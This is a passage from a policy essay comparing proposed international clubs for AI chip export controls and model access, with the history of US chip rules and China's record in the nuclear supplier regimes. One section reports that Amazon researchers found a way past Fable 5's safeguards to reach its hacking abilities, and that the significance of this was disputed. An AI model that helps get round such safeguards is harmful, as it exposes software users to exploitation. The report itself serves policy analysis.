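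A member must hold its own developers to the agency's standards and keep track of its advanced chips. In return, it can keep buying those chips. A state that refuses, and so risks becoming what Belfield calls a "compute haven", cannot buy them in bulk. The ban covers very few goods. Belfield puts the most advanced AI chips at less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The ban also needs only a few suppliers to take part, since the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

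Unlike the NPT, which both the United States and the Soviet Union joined, the design does not include rivals. Belfield expects China to stay outside. He sees the advantage of having every frontier state in one agency, but thinks this unlikely because of the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and American and allied fears of espionage.

### A data centre under Belfield's rules

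Suppose a state with no rules on frontier AI wants a data centre with 100,000 chips, each as fast as an H100. At a third of their full speed, the chips could complete a training run of about 6e26 FLOP in 100 days, nearly six times the common threshold of 1e26.

The state first passes a law requiring developers to notify the government before a frontier training run, assess the risks, protect the weights from theft and let independent testers examine the model. The law also requires large data centres to report how customers use their chips. The agency then checks whether the state complies. Belfield does not settle who makes the final decision. The agency monitors the standards, but under his proposal the participating states reassess a country that returns to compliance. That would leave room for diplomatic favours like the one the nuclear suppliers granted India.

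Once the state qualifies, its data-centre company can order the chips. Each chip has a unique identity, and anyone who sells or resells it records the transfer in a registry, so the last registered holder is responsible if it disappears. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

After delivery, auditors check a random sample of the registered chips. Belfield says random audits would probably be enough to catch smuggling, and the arithmetic supports this for large thefts. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 500 are missing, the chance falls to 78%, and the auditors would have to check about 600 chips to get back to 95%. Small thefts will matter more as better algorithms let smugglers do more with fewer chips.

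The chips could also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would reply a few microseconds late. The check would be easier than he suggests, because the real delay would be tens of milliseconds. Even light takes about 33 milliseconds to cover an extra 5,000 km in each direction.

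If a new government repeals the testing law, the state loses its certification and the members stop selling it chips, but it keeps the 100,000 it already bought. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations soon outclass them, leaving the state behind the frontier. He is right, but the state's data centre still becomes more useful as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, then two years after the chips arrived, the same 100-day run will achieve what would have taken about 5e27 FLOP at the start. Losing certification is therefore a severe penalty for a state that wants to compete with the leading laboratories, but a mild one for a state that wants a dangerous capability the leaders already have.

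Members could go further by selling chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a signed approval from outside. Belfield suggests this mechanism for diverted chips, but members could also use it against a state that had lost its certification. If that state's government restores the law, members can reassess the state and resume sales. Knowing that their chips could be disabled, some buyers might prefer slower Chinese chips that no American ally could switch off.

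### Certifying governments

A ban on chip sales does little to a state that makes its own chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a penalty that could hurt such a state more, because it also restricts what the state can sell. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified jurisdiction at any point in the supply chain, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

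To qualify, a government would need suitable laws and the ability to enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch separate licences for the development and use of models above a compute threshold (1e24 FLOP, for example), for the companies that train those models, and for data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. Members would trade openly with one another and could share the cost of monitoring, which would help poorer governments with few specialists.

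The main models are the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publicly lists those with weak ones. Trager and colleagues also borrow the supplier regimes' no-undercut rule.

The most interesting addition from Trager and colleagues is to make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. This is meant to stop governments from leaving costly sanctions to one another. A member that kept buying from an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. The drawback is that if a very large market left, others might follow.

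The import ban resembles Nordhaus's tariff but would be much harder to administer. A customs officer can apply a tariff to every car from a certain country, but probably could not find out whether an uncertified model had written some of a car's software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products.

They also leave out military AI, on the expectation that agreement on it will be slower. This is a large gap, because a state could pass every test while its defence ministry trained a model that the certifiers never saw. National laws tend to have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act exempts purely military and national-security systems, and reports similar exemptions across its sample.

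Trager and colleagues want a global system but would let a small group of states start it. This may be the only way to get an early agreement, and a working club could give other states a reason to reach agreement too. Trager and colleagues admit that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over nuclear material. Some states might use the monitoring to learn about rivals' laboratories, which is one reason to have national regulators, rather than international inspectors, deal with the companies.

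### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, replaces the neutral certificate with a political test in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants democracies to form a global coalition that makes membership steadily more attractive and staying outside steadily less so. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, he and the head of Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition at that month's G7 summit, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

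Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules. In Amodei's plan for the United States, these rules include compulsory outside testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. In return, they would get faster access to AI's economic benefits and help defending themselves, including shared intelligence and cyberdefence.

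The supply side of Amodei's proposal works like CoCom, while its plan to attract outsiders is closer to a climate club. He would start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries willing to meet the standards. Ideally, he says, the whole world would join.

The essay proposes no agency to decide whether applicants have met its membership conditions. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and the essay describes no inspections and no procedure for expelling a member. This matters more here than in Belfield's plan, because whether a government uses AI for repression is much more contentious than whether its data centres file reports. The existing members would probably judge applicants case by case, and they would have commercial and military reasons to be generous to some.

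### A new export regime for chipmaking equipment

Other proposals copy CoCom more directly and would require much less of their members. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, proposes a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would begin with controls on chipmaking equipment and later extend to the rest of the semiconductor supply chain. The stated aims are to make members' supply chains more resilient and to hold back China's military modernisation and dominance of supply chains.

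A related idea is to keep every Wassenaar member except Russia. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the controls that individual members adopted in 2024 as an early step towards such a regime. It would still have 41 members, many of which make no chipmaking equipment. The six-member version is simpler because every member has something to withhold.

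Neither version sets safety rules for the members' own laboratories. Members would benefit mainly because other members could not undercut them. China could do nothing to regain access to the market, so this kind of club could delay Chinese AI but not make it safer.

Even this limited agreement would be difficult. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, most allies can control advanced chips that the existing regimes do not cover, but often lack equivalents of the American rules that restrict named companies or apply to foreign goods made with American technology. Allies must also be willing to use their powers and able to enforce them. In Europe, the member states rather than the EU issue and enforce the controls. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals, according to CSIS's *New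 Momentum, Old Problems*.

The costs also fall unevenly. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that an allied regime will last only if the United States acknowledges and offsets the losses its controls impose on its partners. Few of the proposals specify who would compensate a Dutch or Japanese company for the orders it gave up.

### Middle powers acting first

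In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) uses this episode to show how exposed America's partners are. Middle powers here are countries with real economic or technical weight but far less AI capacity than the United States or China.

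The most ambitious proposal of this kind is meant to stop the superpowers from building AI that far surpasses human abilities. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* recommends a binding agreement against building such AI, which would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This addresses the problem of how to start a club, which Nordhaus left open, because nobody has to impose costly sanctions while the club is still tiny. The population threshold would be harder to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain and Canada together have more than a fifth of world output but less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or many poorer countries to join.

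Members would accept limits on AI research and outside verification. They would restrict AI-related exports to non-members and stop importing AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would act together so that no single member bore the retaliation alone. In extreme cases they could treat the outsider's research as comparable to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence, even against two nuclear powers.

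The agreement takes its penalties from the climate club and its verification rules from a separate proposal, but it lacks a superpower to bear most of the burden of enforcement. The hope is that each superpower would eventually see a chance to isolate the other by joining first. But the United States could offer one member after another a better deal for leaving, and a country that depends on American troops might not refuse for long. Even according to the proposal for the agreement, sanctions may fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach.

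Other middle-power designs would build AI rather than stop it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) suggests that "bridge powers" pool compute, researchers and specialised data to train frontier models together. According to the paper, the computing capacity within their reach should be enough for the next few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left for American companies years ago and would have to be persuaded to return. The memo warns that the opportunity is closing as training gets more expensive, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*.

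Brookings is less hopeful about competing at the frontier. Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, while the EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for large AI data centres and hopes to attract at least €20 billion of private investment. Brookings therefore recommends sharing some large training runs but concentrating on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and similar systems, where customers may care more about who controls the supplier than about price. Governments would promise to buy from one another's companies. They would still depend on foreign chips. Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings regards as a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 from Nvidia.

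These joint projects resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory, more than any supplier regime. Members share in a common product, and outsiders suffer no penalty. The United States might still object. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, expects pressure on a coalition of liberal democracies to spread to trade and security, and thinks only a committed bloc could hope to resist. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter saying that countries cannot combine the Pax Silica declaration with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter, but its wording could cover a middle-power club as well as a Chinese one.

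The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could make threats in return, since American AI depends on their machines, materials and memory chips. Brookings advises against using this dependence as a weapon, because that would invite the confrontation the coalition is trying to avoid.

| Design | Who belongs | What members must do | What they receive | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
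| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip suppliers and states that meet the agency's standards; probably not China | Regulate frontier training; track chips | Advanced chips; help with research and access | Cannot buy advanced chips in bulk |
| Jurisdictional certification | Any certified jurisdiction, perhaps after a small start | License models, developers and data centres; restrict trade with the uncertified | Trade in AI products and inputs; shared monitoring | Lose export markets and perhaps chip supplies |
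| Coalition of democracies | Democracies first, then others that meet its standards | Coordinate safety rules; reject AI-powered repression; deny chips to adversaries | Chips, economic benefits, mutual defence | Adversaries lose chips and equipment; others miss the benefits |
| CoCom 2.0 | Six chipmaking allies | Apply the same controls to chipmaking equipment | Less risk that another member takes a refused sale | China cannot buy the equipment, whatever its safety rules |
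| Agreement against superintelligence | Middle powers first; superpowers later | Limit AI research; apply joint sanctions | Trade with members; collective protection | Penalties up to full economic isolation |
| Joint middle-power development | Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada and similar countries | Contribute money, compute, data or public contracts | Shared models and infrastructure | No penalty |

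### Risks beyond the club's borders

Amodei's essay drew a quick reply from the Toda Peace Institute. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) objects that neither an AI-designed biological weapon nor a system out of control would stop at the coalition's borders. He argues that a club cannot monitor the laboratories of states it excludes, and that those states have little reason to obey rules they did not help write. He notes that the NPT and the IAEA were designed to include rivals as well as allies. Ryan proposes starting a UN process on verification, giving the most exposed countries a central part in setting standards, and letting a body broader than any coalition certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

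*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a further problem for governments outside the club, which can lose access to the best AI for defending their networks while attackers still have models that are nearly as good. A strict club could therefore leave some countries worse protected than having no club. Amodei mentions bringing benefits to developing countries, but Ryan objects that these countries appear in the essay only as recipients of what the coalition chooses to give.

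The technical governance team at MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Outsiders would then lack the means to build the most dangerous systems, and members could detect and deter those who tried.

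This is a good answer for the many countries with no chip industry, but not for China, so it supports a club of all holders better than it supports Amodei's coalition. It also does not cover published weights.

Ryan's alternative has a troubled history. He recalls that negotiators spent a decade on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but it collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the text. He concludes that work on AI verification should begin early. That seems right, but the episode also shows that one powerful member can cause a broad forum to fail. A small group could test inspection methods in the meantime, provided it wrote rules that outsiders could later accept.

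### Whether a club would speed up the race

Amodei writes that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A Chinese official who believed this would see good reason to hurry, especially if the leading country were also trying to cut off China's chips. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes a similar criticism of his plan. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that American export controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that China must not depend on others. But it also dates the national goal of self-sufficiency to 2020, before the main chip controls of October 2022, so the controls reinforced an existing policy.

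Belfield replies to this objection that existing controls already cut China off and give it no way to regain access. His agreement would at least let China buy again if others could verify its assurances. That would calm the race only if China believed it could qualify, and Belfield himself expects it to be excluded. Trager and colleagues have a better answer in principle, because their certificate does not depend on alliances. The CoCom-style proposals have no answer, because holding China back is part of their purpose.

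Amodei could answer that the race is already under way and that it would be worse for autocracies to win it. This is a serious argument if the main danger is repression or conquest, but a weaker one if the main danger is losing control of AI, because hurrying makes an accident more likely whichever side is ahead.

### Who profits

The countries that would found most of these clubs are also home to the companies that would gain from them. Anthropic publicly supports strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and wants protection against competitors who distil American models. Both policies would hinder its Chinese rivals. Belfield admits that his proposed agreement could seem as unfair as the NPT, because it would allow only some states a powerful technology. He expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent losing access.

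Amodei's interest in the outcome does not make his proposal wrong, and part of it goes against his company's interests because it would let a government block the release of Anthropic's own models. But governments could adopt some parts without the others. Chip controls already exist and have wide support in Washington, whereas compulsory testing would need new law. If governments adopted only the controls, the club would protect its members' lead without making their laboratories any safer.

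Trager and colleagues try to limit this problem by giving states without frontier laboratories seats on the organisation's board, alongside technical experts and civil society. Belfield relies more on keeping the controls narrow, so that they would not cover ordinary chips. Either club would face a harder test if a state applied that met every safety standard and whose laboratory was about to overtake the members' own. Belfield's rules would let that state buy its chips. Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary for export but probably not sufficient, so their members could still refuse to supply it.

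## What the United States and its partners have built so far

No government has yet adopted any of these designs in full. The United States has controlled other countries' access to chips, and for 18 days in 2026 to two AI models, mainly through its own export law. Because that law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, an American rule can restrict foreign companies' sales without giving their governments a say, unlike a supplier regime's control list.

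### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. The United States acted alone at first, so American toolmakers lost sales that Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make, until Japan's restrictions took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September.

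In October 2023 the United States added more chipmaking equipment to its controls, apparently to match the new Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also changed its 2022 test for chips, which had relied partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. A designer could get under that limit by slowing the connections without slowing the processor. The new test used performance density, which is processing power relative to the chip's size. The revision also extended licensing to 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been ordering through intermediaries.

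These matching equipment controls are the closest thing AI has to a supplier regime. Three governments restrict similar machines under their own laws, outside the deadlocked Wassenaar Arrangement. But they have not published a common list or a no-undercut rule, so any of them could loosen its controls without consulting the others.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much more ambitious. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most others had a national quota. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not open-weight models.

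Under the rule, companies and countries that accepted American security conditions could get the large clusters of chips needed for frontier training, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. This is close to Belfield's proposal to exchange chips for safeguards, except that an American agency, rather than the international one he wanted, wrote the safeguards and assigned each country its tier.

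The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the quotas covered a vast range of mainstream products, regardless of how buyers used them or how few they installed. SIA's members sell those products, so it had an interest in opposing the quotas. Still, Belfield's ban was meant to be far narrower, and a broader control gives more countries a reason to look for another supplier.

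The bureau announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. As a result, nobody knows whether the quotas would have persuaded governments to accept the conditions. A government that had started changing its laws to qualify would have wasted the effort.

American policy has kept changing since then. In January 2026 Washington eased its licensing policy for selling Nvidia H200-class chips to China, subject to conditions set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In July it gave the United Arab Emirates the export status it reserves for its most trusted partners. The UAE was the first Arab country to receive it, according to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* (2026).

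### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

For four years Chinese companies could avoid the chip controls by renting chips abroad and using them over the internet, because the controls applied only to deliveries. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

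The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force three days later, is meant to close this route. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

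"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. Running at a third of their full speed for 100 days, 750 H100s could complete a training run of about 4e24 FLOP, or about 4% of the common 1e26 threshold. The limit is well below what a frontier training run needs today. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in about three years 750 H100s will be enough to reach a capability that takes 1e26 FLOP now.

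The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share workloads. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected centres without anyone needing a licence. It could use the chips for experiments or to serve customers, though it could not easily combine them for one training run.

The rule also applies after delivery, which was much less true of earlier sections of the export rules. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents too many to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point. Centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to keep serving them. Exporters must keep records showing that the data centre checks who owns its customers, and if the centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets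 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for five countries where Washington sees a high risk of diversion.

| Who receives the chips | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| A company based in China | A licence, as before |
| An overseas data centre that rents more than the limit to such a company | A licence |
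| A local company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, decided case by case |
| An American company's operation in one of those five countries | No licence under the country rule, if the supplier files monthly reports |
| A buyer in the UAE | A licence, unless the sale involves only certain preapproved entities |

The entry for the UAE comes from Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The country had held its trusted status for about four months.

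Licensing officers will consider how effectively each of the five countries controls exports and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. That gives Malaysia, for example, a reason to tighten its laws. Its trade minister had said the week before the rule came out that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But better controls would only improve each application's chances of approval. The rule also includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Like Nordhaus's tariff, this uses ordinary trade as a threat, but the aim is to get countries to help enforce an American rule rather than adopt a common one.

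The exemption for American companies has a security rationale, because Washington can investigate and punish a company based in the United States more easily than one in Jakarta. It also helps American cloud companies compete with local ones. The United States may license H200s for direct sale to China while requiring a Thai data centre to apply for a licence before renting the same chips to a Chinese customer. Partners asked to give up business for a common policy would want some assurance that the United States was doing the same.

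Washington wrote the rule without these countries. According to The Vanguard USA, the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the work on it. Domestic pressure seems to have mattered, since *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department anxious to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Foreign governments can comment on the same terms as companies until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

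### Pax Silica

In December 2025, Singapore and Israel took part in launching Pax Silica, an American-led political declaration about cooperating on minerals, chips and computing infrastructure. The declaration contains neither a control list nor a no-undercut rule.

The November rule affects both countries even though they took part. Singapore is now on the list of five. Advanced-chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", so factories abroad may need an American licence to ship these designers' chips unless Washington has already approved the designer individually. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for such companies.

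Pax Silica may still help its participants find investors or reduce their dependence on Chinese minerals. But it lacks the main benefit that Belfield and Amodei would offer members of a club for controlling AI, which is dependable access to chips. If the draft State Department letter described by Brookings reflects American policy, participants may have to stay out of some other groups without getting that access in return.

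### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In early June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos 5 model, with safeguards against misuse. When users asked about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, an older model answered instead. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new releases, and stated explicitly that it did not require licensing, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

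Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

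Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but its significance is disputed. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), public reports described a method that gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that these were minor flaws other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

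Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the administration had approved those partners.

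Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to restrict the models again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

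The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers. The episode suggests that access can also be cut off by a company that controls the servers its models run on. Anthropic could cut off the whole world in an evening, but it could not, at short notice, cut off some people and keep serving others. The second letter avoided that problem by naming partners rather than nationalities, and a club that wanted to give its members better access would probably have to do the same.

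### Whether using a model counts as an export

The government did not disclose its legal reasoning at first. Commentators at Lawfare thought the Commerce Department had probably sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter Bloomberg published on 16 June showed that they were right.

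The letter cited two powers. One lets the department require licences when an export might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Japanese. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, members of Congress asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the act requires.

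Even if the department had the power to control the models, it had to show that using one is an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Someone who downloads a model's weights has probably received the technology, but someone who queries Fable 5 receives only an answer. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user gets neither the technology nor the source code. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the bureau's website.

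The government's best reply is that a rival could use those answers to distil the model. But the Harvard Law Review essay gives a good counterexample. Export rules treat source code, which programmers write, differently from object code, which computers run. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code does not count as an export, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source. So the possibility of slow and imperfect copying has not been enough in the past to make sharing something an export.

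An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the restrictions a week later, so the court may never rule on that question. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. The November rule on rented chips has a stronger legal basis because it attaches the licence to the hardware.

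A club that wanted to control access to models would face this problem in every member state. It would also need rules that its members could copy into their own laws. Supplier regimes publish detailed lists, but the June letter named two products of one company and set no technical standard. The November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's entry controlling model weights, which might have served as a starting point. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could still publish a temporary category for models once it knows which capabilities it is concerned about.

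### Trusted partners at Evian

The G7 summit opened in Evian on 15 June, three days after Anthropic switched off its models. At dinner, representatives of several member countries asked Lutnick about a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America's top AI models*. The partners could be countries or companies. The allies argued that better models would help them defend their networks against rivals, especially China.

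This would have been a club benefit, and the allies were asking to join. But the talks were exploratory and produced no agreement that evening. The Next Web does not report any offer from the allies in return, such as common rules on testing or on who may use the models. An arrangement would be closer to a licence than to a club if one government decided whom to trust and the others promised nothing.

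The phrase appeared again in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, with a narrower meaning. The partners that Anthropic announced that day were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so the allied governments that had raised the idea were still waiting. Four days later the restrictions ended for everyone, which removed the immediate reason to negotiate.

Access for allies has since depended on Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives vetted organisations advanced models to search for flaws in software. Anthropic planned to work with American officials to extend Mythos 5 through the programme to more partners at home and abroad, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. A foreign bank or power company may well get a good model this way, but its government has no vote on the criteria for access and no guarantee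 that Washington won't change them.

### The network of testing institutes

The network of government AI testing bodies formed in San Francisco in November 2024 is the most equal of these arrangements and the least powerful. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare their methods, because small differences in how testers question a model can change the result. No member can require a company to submit a model to the network, and the network cannot stop a release.

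The Fable 5 case involved two of its members. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government both helped test the model's safeguards before its release. But the Commerce Department acted on a report from another company, and its order, as worded, shut out British testers along with all other foreigners. Before lifting the order, officials relied on the department's own testing centre, which called the improved safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The published accounts contain no mention of a joint assessment with Britain.

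A common scale for rating how serious such flaws are might have helped, because much of the argument was about exactly that. Anthropic is now developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, modelled on the scoring system for ordinary software vulnerabilities. The institutes could usefully test and adopt it, which would give the network a common way of measuring, similar to the nuclear suppliers' instructions for measuring machine tools.

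China has never been a member of the network. Members can download and test Chinese open-weight models, but they cannot see how Chinese laboratories test models before release or how they handle models they never release. A laboratory accident could begin with either kind of model.

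## China's record inside one regime and outside three

China applied to join two supplier regimes in 2004. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted it that year, but the MTCR never has. China has now been a member of one and outside the other for more than twenty years, while its companies have kept selling to some of the same customers. This record is probably the best available evidence of how China might treat the rules of an AI club, but it is imperfect because those regimes restrict only exports, and an AI club might also restrict what China builds at home.

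### From uranium sales to membership

In the 1980s China was the kind of seller that worried the regimes' members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, American intelligence concluded in 1983 that China had been exporting nuclear material without IAEA safeguards since 1981, "mainly to earn hard currency". Abdul Qadeer Khan later claimed that in 1982 China gave Pakistan 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs, and the blueprint of a weapon it had already tested. The Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* recounts this claim, along with reports that Khan sold the same design to Libya.

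China joined the NPT in 1992. In May 1996, while Washington was considering sanctions over China's nuclear sales to Pakistan, China promised not to help any nuclear facility outside safeguards. It issued regulations on nuclear exports in September 1997 and joined the Zangger Committee a month later. The committee grew out of the Vienna meetings of the early 1970s and interprets the NPT's rule on exports. It asks for safeguards on the exported goods and the nuclear material the buyer makes with them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires them on all of the buyer's nuclear activities. By joining only the committee, China could keep selling reactors to Pakistan, which does not let inspectors into its weapons plants.

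China had to accept the stricter rule when it joined the suppliers' group in 2004. The Bush administration supported China's application, but some members of Congress objected that China had not been applying the rule in Pakistan.

### The reactors at Chashma

On 5 May 2004, shortly before the group decided on China's application, China signed a contract to build a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. It had started work on the first in the early 1990s. The safeguards rule would have forbidden the sale, but it did not apply to contracts China had signed before joining. The other members accepted the contract despite its convenient timing.

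In October 2008, four years after joining the group, China agreed to build two more reactors at the site. American officials said it would need an exemption from the group, like the one India had received in September 2008. In July 2010 a State Department official told Congress that the United States would vote against one. In September 2010 China replied that the new reactors were "based on" an agreement it had made with Pakistan in 2003 and would be under IAEA safeguards. It went ahead without an exemption.

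The American interpretation seems better. Exempting old contracts lets a new member keep its promises to customers. But China and Pakistan agreed on these two reactors only in 2008, and if an earlier agreement to cooperate were enough to exempt them, China could keep adding reactors indefinitely. The site now has five Chinese reactor projects, and the United States considers only the first two consistent with China's commitments.

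The safeguards on the reactors make it harder to use them for weapons. The objection is that Pakistan gets the benefits of nuclear trade while keeping other plants closed to inspectors. Critics said the same about India's exemption, which made it awkward for Washington to press this objection. In 2011 an American official called the reactors inconsistent with China's obligations but also expressed support for meeting Pakistan's energy needs. The Carnegie Endowment argued that year that the two reactors would cover only about a fifth of the country's electricity shortfall.

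The United States asked the group to change the rule for India and lobbied until every member agreed, whereas China relied on its own interpretation of the rule, which nobody could overrule. An AI club that exempted existing contracts for chips or data centres should expect applicants to sign as many as they can before joining. It could reduce the problem by asking each applicant for a complete list of its contracts in advance.

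### India's application

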